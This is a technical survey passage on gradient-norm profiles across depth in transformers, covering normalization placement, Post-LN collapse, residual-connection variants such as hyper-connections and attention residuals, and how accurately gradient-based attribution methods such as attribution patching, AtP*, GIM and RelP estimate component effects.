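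Raw weight-gradient norms also depend on the number of weights. At the width of the 12-layer baseline, a standard block has about 7.1 million weights and a block without attention has 4.7 million. If every weight had a gradient of the same typical size, the smaller block's gradient norm would be 18% lower. A raw profile would show a dip at that block, but Ye's adjustment for parameter count removes it.

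Training programs usually log only the total gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared norms. A serious failure can be hard to detect from this number. If each of 36 blocks has a gradient norm of 0.04, the total norm is 0.24. If 35 of those norms fell to almost zero, the total would be about 0.04, a sixfold drop that could be mistaken for ordinary variation between runs.

### The product of residual Jacobians

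A residual layer computes $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$, where $x_\ell$ holds the stream at all positions and $F_\ell$ is the attention layer or MLP. The *Jacobian* $J_\ell$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F_\ell$: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$. With gradients as row vectors, the chain rule gives

$$g_\ell = g_{\ell+1}(I + J_\ell)$$

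The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection, which copies the stream forward unchanged. Applying the rule repeatedly, from the final stream $x_N$ back to layer $\ell$, gives a product:

$$g_\ell = g_N (I + J_{N-1})(I + J_{N-2}) \cdots (I + J_\ell) = g_N\Big(I + \sum_{k=\ell}^{N-1} J_k + \dots\Big)$$

The dots stand for all products of two or more Jacobians.

Small changes per layer compound quickly in such a product. If each of 60 layers increases the gradient's norm by 5%, the norm grows by a factor of $1.05^{60} \approx 19$. If each layer decreases it by 5%, the norm shrinks to $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$ of its original value. The gradients reaching the first layers of these two networks differ in norm by a factor of about 400.

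The identity term carries the output gradient to every depth, but the other terms can outweigh or cancel it. In the growing example, the identity contributes 1 to the total of 19, the sixty single Jacobians 3, and the longer products almost 15. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives an example of cancellation, in which the layers alternately multiply the stream by $1 + a$ and $1 - a$. Each pair of layers multiplies the gradient by $1 - a^2$, so with $a = 0.5$, 60 layers reduce it to about 0.0002 of its original size, even though every layer has a residual connection.

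### Normalization before or after the layer

*Pre-LN* designs normalize the input of each layer, and *Post-LN* designs, like the original transformer, normalize the stream after adding the layer's output:

$$\text{Pre-LN: } x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(\text{LN}(x_\ell)), \qquad \text{Post-LN: } x_{\ell+1} = \text{LN}(x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell))$$

Let $J_F$ be the Jacobian of the attention layer or MLP alone and $J_{\text{LN}}$ that of the normalization. The backward factor is $I + J_F J_{\text{LN}}$ in Pre-LN and $J_{\text{LN}}(I + J_F)$ in Post-LN. The normalization acts only on the gradient that passes through the layer in Pre-LN, but in Post-LN it also acts on the gradient that passes through the residual connection, so the expanded Post-LN product has no plain identity term.

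For a vector $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and normalized version $\hat{y}$, the Jacobian of LayerNorm is

$$J_{\text{LN}}(y) = \frac{\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)}{\sigma}\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} - \tfrac{1}{d}\hat{y}\hat{y}^{\top}\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The bracket removes two directions, and the division by $\sigma$ rescales the rest, so the normalization multiplies a gradient's length by at most $\max|\gamma|/\sigma$. Consider a Post-LN layer with $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 1.2$ whose factor $I + J_F$ lengthens the gradient by 10%. Its overall gain is at most $1.1/1.2 \approx 0.92$, and 72 such layers leave no more than 0.2% of the gradient. Post-LN can still pass gradients back steadily, but only if the two effects nearly balance in every layer.

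A rough calculation shows what shape to expect from Pre-LN. Assume that each layer adds an independent vector of variance 1 to the stream, that $J_F$ preserves a gradient's length, and that the gradients from the layer and the residual connection are perpendicular. After $k$ layers the stream has variance $k$, so the normalization divides the layer's gradient by $\sqrt{k}$, and the squared length grows by a factor of $1 + 1/k$. The product of these factors is simple:

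$$\frac{\lVert g_\ell \rVert^2}{\lVert g_N \rVert^2} = \prod_{k=\ell}^{N-1}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\Big) = \frac{N}{\ell}$$

With 60 layers, the gradient norm at layer 1 is about 7.7 times the norm at the output, but at layer 15 it is only twice the output norm. An ordinary Pre-LN profile should therefore start high, fall quickly and then flatten.

### Two stalled runs and one that trained

Emadi compared the two designs in GPT-2-style models with 36 blocks and 774 million parameters, training each for 2,000 weight updates with the same three seeds and the same order of FineWeb text. The table gives the raw weight-gradient norm of each block, numbered from 0 to 35, at the last recorded checkpoint.

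| Run | Final loss | Norms in earlier blocks | Norms in final blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN, two seeds | about 7.67 | at most 0.000007 (blocks 0–33) | 0.04 (block 35) |
| Post-LN, third seed | 4.98 | 0.023 on average (blocks 0–29) | 0.14–0.20 |
| Pre-LN, same seed as the row above | about 4.5 | 0.15 in block 0, then 0.02–0.06 | 0.02–0.06 |

The Pre-LN profile has roughly the shape the calculation predicts. Two of the three Post-LN runs stopped improving after about 250 updates. The third learned, and its gradients were larger near the output. A comparison with one seed per design could therefore have shown either a total failure of Post-LN or a moderate difference between the designs.

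In the stalled profile, almost the whole drop in gradient norm happens between blocks 35 and 33. The norm at block 35 is at least 5,700 times the norm at block 0. If every block shrank the gradient by the same factor, that factor would be 0.78, and the norm at block 33 would be 0.024. It is actually at most 0.000007, so the drop doesn't look like a small loss compounding steadily across blocks.

Gradients this small also reduce the optimizer's step sizes. Emadi used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size plus a constant of $10^{-8}$. This normally makes the step size almost independent of the gradient's scale, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.06 in the Pre-LN profile matters little. But each block has 19.7 million weights, so a gradient norm of 0.000007 corresponds to about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ per weight, well below the constant. A typical weight's step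 would shrink to about a seventh of its usual size.

These profiles compare models after equal numbers of updates, when their losses were very different, so some of the contrast between the third Post-LN run and the Pre-LN run may come from their stage of training. Emadi also counted spikes, defined as updates at which the total gradient norm exceeded twice its recent median. Post-LN runs had about 35 on average and Pre-LN runs had nine. Several spikes occurred at the same updates in both designs. Because the runs used the same data order, some spikes may come from the data rather than the architecture.

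### Softmax sensitivity

One possible cause of vanishing gradients is attention that has locked onto single tokens, since the derivatives of the attention scores are then zero. Emadi derived exactly how sensitive the softmax is for any set of attention weights $p$. If every score changes by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most $\theta(p)\,\epsilon$, with

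$$\theta(p) = 4 \max_S \, p(S)\big(1 - p(S)\big)$$

Here $S$ is any set of positions and $p(S)$ is their combined weight. The sensitivity $\theta$ reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the positions can form two groups of equal weight. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven but still give $\theta = 1$. A single weight of 0.9 gives $\theta = 0.36$, and a weight of 1 gives zero.

Finding the best set $S$ is computationally hard for long sequences, so Emadi computed a lower bound on $\theta$ for samples of attention rows in the first, middle and last layers. In the Pre-LN runs, the largest weight in a row rose from an average of 0.010 to 0.174 during training, but the median bound stayed at 0.995 or above in every sampled layer. So attention can become much more selective while most rows stay almost as sensitive as possible. A minority of rows lost sensitivity, mostly in the middle layer.

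In the stalled Post-LN runs, attention stayed nearly uniform, with bounds close to 1, so softmax saturation doesn't explain why the early blocks received almost no gradient.

### Why Post-LN collapses

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, trace the failure to token vectors that become too similar. They measure similarity as the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies in their mean:

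$$t = \frac{n \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

For $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, $t = 1/n$, and for identical vectors, $t = 1$.

Even in an untrained model, the vectors at different positions grow more similar from layer to layer. An untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens so far, so position 100 receives the average of 100 values and position 101 receives nearly the same average. Attention thus adds similar vectors to neighbouring positions. Post-LN rescales the residual stream after every layer, which keeps attention's relative contribution constant. In Pre-LN the stream grows, so later attention layers change it less. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues subtracted the even-averaging part from the attention matrices of untrained models. Removing all of it eliminated most of the growth in similarity.

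During training, a second mechanism makes the similarity hard to undo. The vectors entering each normalization grow longer, and RMSNorm divides the returning gradient by their root mean square. For identical tokens, Wang and colleagues bound a layer's gain by

$$c = \frac{\alpha \sqrt{d}}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where $y$ is the vector entering the normalization and $\alpha$ is the gain of the factor $I + J_F$. They tracked both parts in a 48-block model with about 180 million parameters. At a learning rate of 0.0008, token similarity and loss jumped around step 2,644. The gain $\alpha$ rose, but $\lVert y \rVert$ grew faster, and $c$ fell below 1 in most of the measured layers. Within about ten steps, gradient norms in early blocks dropped by orders of magnitude, while those in late blocks changed much less. With $c = 0.9$ throughout, the model's 96 layers would leave at most 0.004% of the gradient.

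The same model trained for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006 without collapsing. Wang and colleagues explain why a collapsed network has trouble recovering, but not what triggers the jump at a particular step.

They also prove that when the final vectors are identical, a network can do no better than predict how often each token occurs overall. Once it does, the weight gradients in its collapsed layers are exactly zero. Lu splits a weight gradient into a mean part and a deviation part. Here the deviation part is zero because the inputs all equal their mean, and the mean part is zero because the errors average to zero, even though individual tokens still have large error signals. The loss of collapsed runs settled near the value for predicting overall token frequencies. Emadi's stalled runs had constant loss and uniform attention, so they may be in the same state, but Emadi did not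 measure token similarity.

### Repairing Post-LN

Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, try to keep both parts of the Post-LN factor close to 1. For a model with $N$ attention and MLP layers, each layer computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = \text{LN}\Big(x_\ell + \tfrac{1}{N}F_\ell(\text{LN}(x_\ell))\Big)$$

Dividing by $N$ limits how much the gradient can grow across layers. Even if every $F_\ell$ and its inner normalization together had a gain of 1 in the same direction, 96 layers would multiply the gradient by only $(1 + 1/96)^{96} \approx 2.7$. A penalty in the training loss discourages the variance entering the outer normalization from exceeding 1, so that the normalization doesn't shrink the gradient much. Without this penalty, a 96-block model diverged late in training at a high learning rate.

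In 48-block models with tuned learning rates, KiteNorm reached a validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 19.1, against 20.2 for Pre-LN with GPT-2's initialization and 24.8 for plain Post-LN. KEEL, another recent fix, reached 20.3.

Trochelmann and colleagues plotted the raw weight-gradient norm of the MLP output matrix for only two models, KiteNorm and Pre-LN, each with 1.3 billion parameters, and only at the last training step. KiteNorm's gradient norm decayed no more across layers than Pre-LN's, and its profile was slightly flatter. However, both models used a learning rate of 0.001, which suited KiteNorm better. KiteNorm reached a perplexity of 14.9, while Pre-LN had loss spikes and ended at 16.0, worse than the 15.5 it reached at half that learning rate.

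The levels of the two profiles aren't comparable either, because the factor $1/N$ also scales the weight gradients inside $F_\ell$. A cleaner test would compare only the shapes of the profiles, at matched loss, and compute the gradients from the loss without the penalty.

### Hyper-connections and gain magnitude

Another group of designs changes the residual connection itself. Hyper-connections keep $n$ parallel streams, usually four, as the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$:

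$$X_{\ell+1} = H_\ell X_\ell + b_\ell^{\top} F_\ell(a_\ell X_\ell)$$

The weights $a_\ell$ combine the streams into one input for the layer, $b_\ell$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H_\ell$ mixes the streams. A learned $H_\ell$ replaces the fixed identity matrix of an ordinary residual connection, so the path that skips the layers is a product of mixing matrices, $M = H_{N-1} \cdots H_\ell$.

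Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measure the *gain magnitude* of this product. The forward gain is its largest absolute row sum and the backward gain is its largest absolute column sum, averaged over the tokens of a sequence. For example, the matrix

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has row and column sums of 1.1, and multiplying 60 copies gives a gain of $1.1^{60} \approx 300$. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the gain peaked at nearly 3,000. The loss of that model rose suddenly around step 12,000, when its total gradient norm also became unstable.

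Their constrained version, mHC, requires the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. The program makes the entries positive by exponentiating them, then rescales the columns and rows in turn for 20 rounds. The rows and columns of products of such matrices also sum to 1, so the ideal gain is 1 at any depth. Because 20 rounds only approximate the constraint, the maximum measured gain was about 1.6. The total gradient norm stayed about as steady as with ordinary residual connections, and the final loss was 0.021 lower.

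The fall from nearly 3,000 to 1.6 describes the mixing matrices alone. The whole gradient also passes through the attention layers and MLPs, whose Jacobians don't appear in $M$. A gain of 1 doesn't even guarantee that the mixing path preserves every gradient. The matrix

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}$$

satisfies the mHC constraint and leaves a gradient shared equally by both streams unchanged. A gradient that is positive on one stream and equally negative on the other shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per layer, to about two millionths after 60 layers. The gain magnitude would still be 1. To compare the gradients of two such designs, a researcher also needs the activation gradient of each stream or the weight gradient of each block. Xie and colleagues plot the gain by layer but the gradient norm only as a total.

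### Attention residuals

*Attention residuals* let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) puts them in one notation with ordinary residuals and hyper-connections, as different ways of mixing information across depth. If $o_0$ is the token vector and $o_i$ the output of layer $i$, the input for read $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \alpha_{t,i}\, o_i$$

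where the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ are a softmax over the scores $z_{t,i} = q_t \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(o_i)$ and $q_t$ is a learned vector. By contrast, as *Depth Memory* (2026) points out, Pre-LN gives every earlier output the same weight. To save memory, a block version sums the outputs of several consecutive layers and assigns one weight to each sum.

Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, derives the gradient that one read sends back to an earlier output. Let $g$ be the gradient at $h_t$. Dropping the index $t$, it is

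$$\alpha_i\, g + \alpha_i \langle g,\, o_i - h \rangle \nabla_{o_i} z_i$$

The first term passes the gradient directly to the earlier output, scaled by its weight. The second accounts for the effect of $o_i$ on the weights. An early layer receives such a contribution from every later read, including the last one before the output, so part of its gradient skips all the layers in between. The learned weights determine the size of each contribution, and the design does not force the profile to be flat.

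In the original report, *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi team (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They found that attention residuals made both the size of layer outputs and the gradients more uniform across depth than Pre-LN did, and improved results on every task they evaluated.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, compared profiles of gradients adjusted for parameter count, measured for each block at the end of training. Pre-LN had large gradients in shallow blocks and progressively smaller ones in deep blocks. Attention residuals reduced this imbalance, and so did their own design, which keeps several streams and updates each by interpolation:

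$$s' = (1 - \beta)s + \beta F(h)$$

Each update multiplies the gradient along a stream's direct path by $1 - \beta$, so the gate $\beta$ has to stay small. In one 12-block configuration, $\beta$ starts at about 0.047, which leaves 36% of the direct gradient after 21 updates.

Their largest models have 36 blocks and 770 million parameters. The final validation losses were 2.621 for Pre-LN, 2.592 for full attention residuals and 2.586 for the best gated version. Their plots show gradients on a scale of $10^{-5}$ per weight. Emadi's blocks have the same width, and a raw norm of 0.04 in them converts to about $0.9 \times 10^{-5}$ per weight, so raw and per-weight values that differ by a factor of thousands can describe gradients of similar size.

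Su measured total gradient norms, averaged over whole training runs, which give no information about depth. Su's low-rank version computes the routing scores from only the last few entries of each output.

| Model | Residual design | Mean total gradient norm | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Ordinary Pre-LN | 0.978 | 2.997 |
| | Full attention residuals | 1.003 | 2.972 |
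| | Low-rank, normalizing the selected entries | 0.786 | 2.944 |
| | Low-rank, normalizing the full vector | 0.840 | 2.943 |
| 1 billion parameters | Block attention residuals | 0.975 | 2.800 |
| | Low-rank | 0.785 | 2.780 |
| 4 billion parameters | Block attention residuals | 1.022 | 2.738 |
| | Low-rank | 0.806 | 2.706 |

At 1 and 4 billion parameters, the low-rank version had both a smaller total norm and a lower loss. In the smaller models, however, full attention residuals had a slightly larger norm than Pre-LN but a lower loss, and the two low-rank versions had almost equal losses but different norms. Su therefore cautions against treating a lower norm as the explanation for a lower loss.

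### What a flat profile supports

A flat profile is good evidence that a network is trainable at its depth, because it rules out a sharp drop like the one in Emadi's stalled runs. It is weaker evidence that all layers learn equally well. Most of a batch gradient can be noise, as in the earlier noise-scale example, so a profile could be flat mainly because the noise is spread evenly across layers. Averaging gradients over many batches before taking the norm would reduce this noise.

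A flat gradient profile does not show that every layer is equally useful, and testing whether layers with larger gradients matter more requires ablation. Zheng and colleagues tested usefulness separately by removing one block at a time without retraining. In the Pre-LN model, removing an early block ruined performance, while deeper blocks were largely dispensable. In the gated model, removing any one of the tested blocks raised perplexity by at most 13.7, and the damage was spread more evenly across blocks.

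That contrast is less clear than it looks because the test left out the gated model's first blocks. The model fills its streams there, so removing a block would break the computation. Pre-LN was most fragile at these same depths. Comparing both models over the same range of blocks would show how much of the difference remains.

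## Scoring heads, MLPs and layers by gradient

Removing whole blocks, as Zheng and colleagues did, shows which blocks a model needs for predicting text in general. Researchers often ask narrower questions, such as which heads help a model pick the right name to finish a sentence, and whether a new variant uses similar heads. Gradients can estimate every component's contribution at once. However, the accuracy of these estimates varies with the type of component and the model's design, so using them to compare variants is risky.

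### From masks to swapped activations

The mask gradient of Michel and colleagues was an early score of this kind. They divided each layer's scores by their L2 norm, ranked all the heads in the model, and removed the lowest-ranked heads first. This normalization suits pruning, but it erases differences in overall level between layers, so a comparison across depth needs the unnormalized scores. A mask score describes a head only in the intact model because, as *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) notes, removing any head changes the gradients of the others. *Greedy-Gnorm* therefore recomputes the scores during pruning.

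*Activation patching* isolates one behaviour by comparing two prompts that differ in a single detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The metric $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before the softmax. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the altered prompt, and records the change in $M$. Anything the model does identically on both prompts, such as expecting a name, does not contribute to this change.

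Researchers can also swap activations in the other direction, from the original prompt into the altered one, and the results can differ. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one of them in the original run changes nothing, but restoring one in the altered run recovers the answer. A comparison of variants should therefore use the same direction throughout.

Every swap takes its own forward pass, so testing small components takes a lot of compute because there are so many of them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

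*Attribution patching* estimates all the swaps together. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the altered one, and $\Delta = a' - a$. With everything else in the original run left free to respond to the swap, $M$ is a function of $a$, and

$$M(a') - M(a) = \int_0^1 \Delta \cdot \nabla M(a + t\Delta)\, dt \;\approx\; \Delta \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

The integral is exact, but attribution patching approximates it by using the gradient at the start of the path in place of the gradient along the whole path. It can then score all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. Setting $a' = 0$ gives $-a \cdot \nabla M(a)$, which is the mask gradient with its sign reversed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applies the same approximation to the connections between components.

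### A worked example

Suppose one head looks back at the two names and copies the one it attends to. Let $s$ be the amount by which its attention score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". If it attends only to these two positions, its attention weight on "Mary" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Copying a name adds up to 4 to that name's logit, so

$$M = 4p - 4(1 - p) = 8p - 4$$

On the original prompt, $s = 5$, which gives $p = 0.993$ and $M = 3.95$. On the altered prompt, $s = -5$ and $M = -3.95$. Swapping the head's behaviour changes $M$ by $-7.89$.

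We first take the head's output as the component and summarize it by $y = 2p - 1$, so that $M = 4y$. The swap moves $y$ from 0.987 to $-0.987$, the gradient is 4, and the estimate is $4 \times (-1.973) = -7.89$. The estimate is exact because $M$ is linear in the output.

The head's query affects $M$ only through $s$. The gradient of $M$ with respect to $s$ is $8p(1 - p) = 0.053$, and the swap changes $s$ by $-10$, so the estimate for the same head and pair of prompts is $-0.53$, which is 7% of the true effect.

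### Saturated and redundant attention

The query estimate fails because the softmax is *saturated*, with almost all the attention on one token. Kramár and colleagues found many such underestimates among keys and queries in Pythia-12B, a public language model. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the swapped query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the weight on "Mary" falls by 0.987 and the weight on "John" rises by the same amount. Multiplying these changes by their gradients, 4 and $-4$, and adding the results gives $-7.89$. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

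*Integrated gradients* instead sample the gradient at several points along the path. Five evenly spaced points, at $s = 4, 2, 0, -2$ and $-4$, give an average gradient of 0.793 and an estimate of $-7.93$. Running a separate path for every component would be slow, so the widely used EAP-IG version moves the model's input in small steps from one prompt to the other. All activations then change together, and each step provides gradients for every component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the score as the component's activation difference times the gradient averaged over these steps. This reduces the saturation problem, but the average no longer equals the exact integral for swapping one component alone.

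Gradients can also vanish when attention is spread over several positions. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first score only shifts weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores fall. Patching either score separately would also show no effect, so activation patching is misleading here too, and approximating it more accurately would not help.

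Their method, GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even.
- It treats the scale factor in each normalization as a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, such as attention weights and values, it halves the gradient so that the two don't both receive full credit.

Suppose the scores in the example were 4, 4 and 0. The third position has 0.9% of the attention at the ordinary temperature of 1 and 6.3% at a temperature of 2, where the derivative with respect to the first score is also several times larger. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's predictions do not change. GIM is designed to credit redundant components, so its scores are unsuitable as estimates of the effect of a single swap.

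### Normalization and activation functions

Normalization can make the gradient estimate inaccurate when a swap replaces a large part of the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two entries, $(10, 0)$, and a simplified normalization divides it by its length to get $(1, 0)$. Let $M$ be 4 times the first normalized entry. Swapping in $(0, 10)$ changes $M$ from 4 to 0, so the true effect is $-4$. The estimated effect is 0 because the gradient at $(10, 0)$ is zero. A small change to the first entry alters only the vector's length, which normalization removes, and a small change to the second entry affects the first normalized entry only to second order.

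Holding the length constant at 10 during the backward pass gives a gradient of $(0.4, 0)$ and an estimate of exactly $-4$. This works because both vectors have the same length. It would be less accurate for a swap that made the stream much longer or shorter.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine this repair with others from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a family of rules for dividing a model's output among the values that produced it. RelP multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from these rules instead of the gradient:

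| Part of the model | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the standard deviation or root mean square constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | Write the function as the input times a factor, and hold the factor constant |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient |
| Product of two branches in a gated MLP | Give each branch half the credit |

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, shows why the second rule helps. It equals $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x = -0.75$, its slope is only 0.0008. Moving the input from there to 1 raises the output by 1.01, but the gradient gives an estimate of only 0.001. Holding $\Phi$ at its original value of 0.227 gives an estimate of 0.40, which is still well below the true change but large enough that a researcher would no longer dismiss the neuron.

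Relevance methods differ most in how they treat attention. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain that one earlier extension to transformers holds the attention weights constant, so all credit goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. A variant, AttnLRP, splits the credit equally between attention weights and values, and passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The earlier rule would hide much of the design change in a comparison of attention patterns because it gives queries and keys no credit.

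A direct experiment casts doubt on normalization as the main source of error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. They then tested attribution patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary kind. Without LayerNorm, the errors were no smaller than in a control model fine-tuned for equally long with LayerNorm in place.

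Yet Jafari and colleagues got much better residual-stream estimates in the ordinary GPT-2 Small by changing only the treatment of normalization and GELU. Together, the two results suggest that GELU causes much of the error, or that correcting normalization helps only alongside the GELU rule. Edin and colleagues likewise found that their corrections worked much better together than separately. The inference is tentative because fine-tuning without LayerNorm changes the network in other ways. For example, the first token's activations no longer grow to several times the length of the other tokens' activations.

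### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is $+5$ and its indirect effect is $-4.5$, for a total of $0.5$. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, which is ten times too small.

AtP\* deals with this using GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer model where one later layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.05. The average is $(5 + 22 \times 0.05)/23 = 0.27$, which is still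 too low but is about five times the plain estimate and more likely to prompt a closer look.

GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues found that exact cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the need for GradDrop. They recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend using only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

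### Accuracy by component and model

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts with two names. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the effects measured by activation patching, rounded to two decimals. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates and the measured effects lie on a rising straight line. In each cell, attribution patching comes before the slash and RelP after it.

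| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
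| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 |

Plain attribution patching works well for attention outputs in six of the eight models, but for MLP outputs it works well only in Gemma2-2B. A model's family alone doesn't predict how accurate the method will be. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large differ mainly in size, yet the correlation for attention falls from 0.96 in Medium to 0.46 in Large, and the correlation for MLPs falls from 0.55 to almost zero. RelP is more accurate in every case except attention in GPT-2 Small, though it too is much less accurate in Qwen2-7B.

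A few components can dominate these correlations. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were particularly poor for the first MLP but mostly fine for the other layer outputs. The first MLP acts much like an extension of the token embedding, so changing a word changes its output a lot. Recomputing the correlation without it would show whether the estimates are poor for MLPs in general or only for this one.

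Edin and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They removed the parts that each method ranked highest and measured how much the model's output fell, with a larger fall meaning a better ranking. For internal representations in Llama-3.2 1B, GIM was clearly best in early layers, but integrated gradients were slightly better in middle and late layers. Other models showed similar patterns. A comparison of layers at different depths can therefore depend on the method used.

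Edin and colleagues also ranked input tokens. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the tokens chosen by integrated gradients lowered the output of Qwen-2.5 3B by 48% on average, but left that of Qwen-2.5 1.5B unchanged. Removing the tokens chosen by GIM lowered the outputs by 61% and 68%, respectively. GIM's temperature correction sometimes made results worse on the 1.5B model, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'. Edin and colleagues could not establish whether the larger gradients were the reason. They had chosen the temperature of 2 using Gemma-2 2B, so it may suit some designs better than others.

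### When the error differs between variants

These differences matter because a design change can alter a score's accuracy without altering the behaviour it is meant to measure. Suppose heads and MLPs each have a total effect of 2 in both variant A and variant B. The gradient captures 90% of every effect in A, but in B it captures 90% of the heads' effects and only 50% of the MLPs'. The estimated MLP share is then 50% in A and 36% in B, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that B relies more on attention.

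High correlations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the correlation for MLPs would be 1 even if every MLP estimate in B were exactly half the true effect. The evidence on AtP\* has a similar gap, since Kramár and colleagues tested how well it ranks components but not whether its estimates are the right size.

Baroni and colleagues' models provide a real example with a different score, *direct logit attribution*, which estimates how much a component's output changes a token's logit directly rather than through later layers. The score holds the scale of the final normalization fixed, even though removing the component would change that scale. For attention heads, the average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 Small, 58% after ordinary fine-tuning, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. If a researcher used this score to compare the models, part of the difference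 would come from an error that only the design with LayerNorm has.

A relevance method can use different rules for different variants. Jafari and colleagues applied the rule for gated MLPs to Qwen2 and Gemma2 but not to GPT-2 or Pythia, which have no such gates. If a new variant adds gated MLPs to a baseline without them, RelP applies a halving step when scoring the variant but not the baseline.

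The choice of method can affect the results more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani scored heads and MLP blocks in five models on six tasks, using both EAP-IG and RelP. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example was only 0.36. They also built a *circuit* for each task, a set of components that supports the behaviour, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

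This is consistent with RelP's high correlations with activation patching, because a few large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, whereas a rank correlation depends on the order of every component, including many with almost no effect. But if EAP-IG and RelP disagree about how two variants differ, a researcher needs real swaps to settle the question.

In models as small as the 12-layer baseline, the researcher can run real swaps from the start. Swapping each of its 84 heads and MLPs on 100 prompt pairs takes 8,400 forward passes on short texts. Gradients are more useful for finer units, such as single neurons at single positions. The researcher can swap a random sample of these units in each variant and plot the gradient estimates against the true effects. If the slopes differ between variants, their score levels are not comparable.

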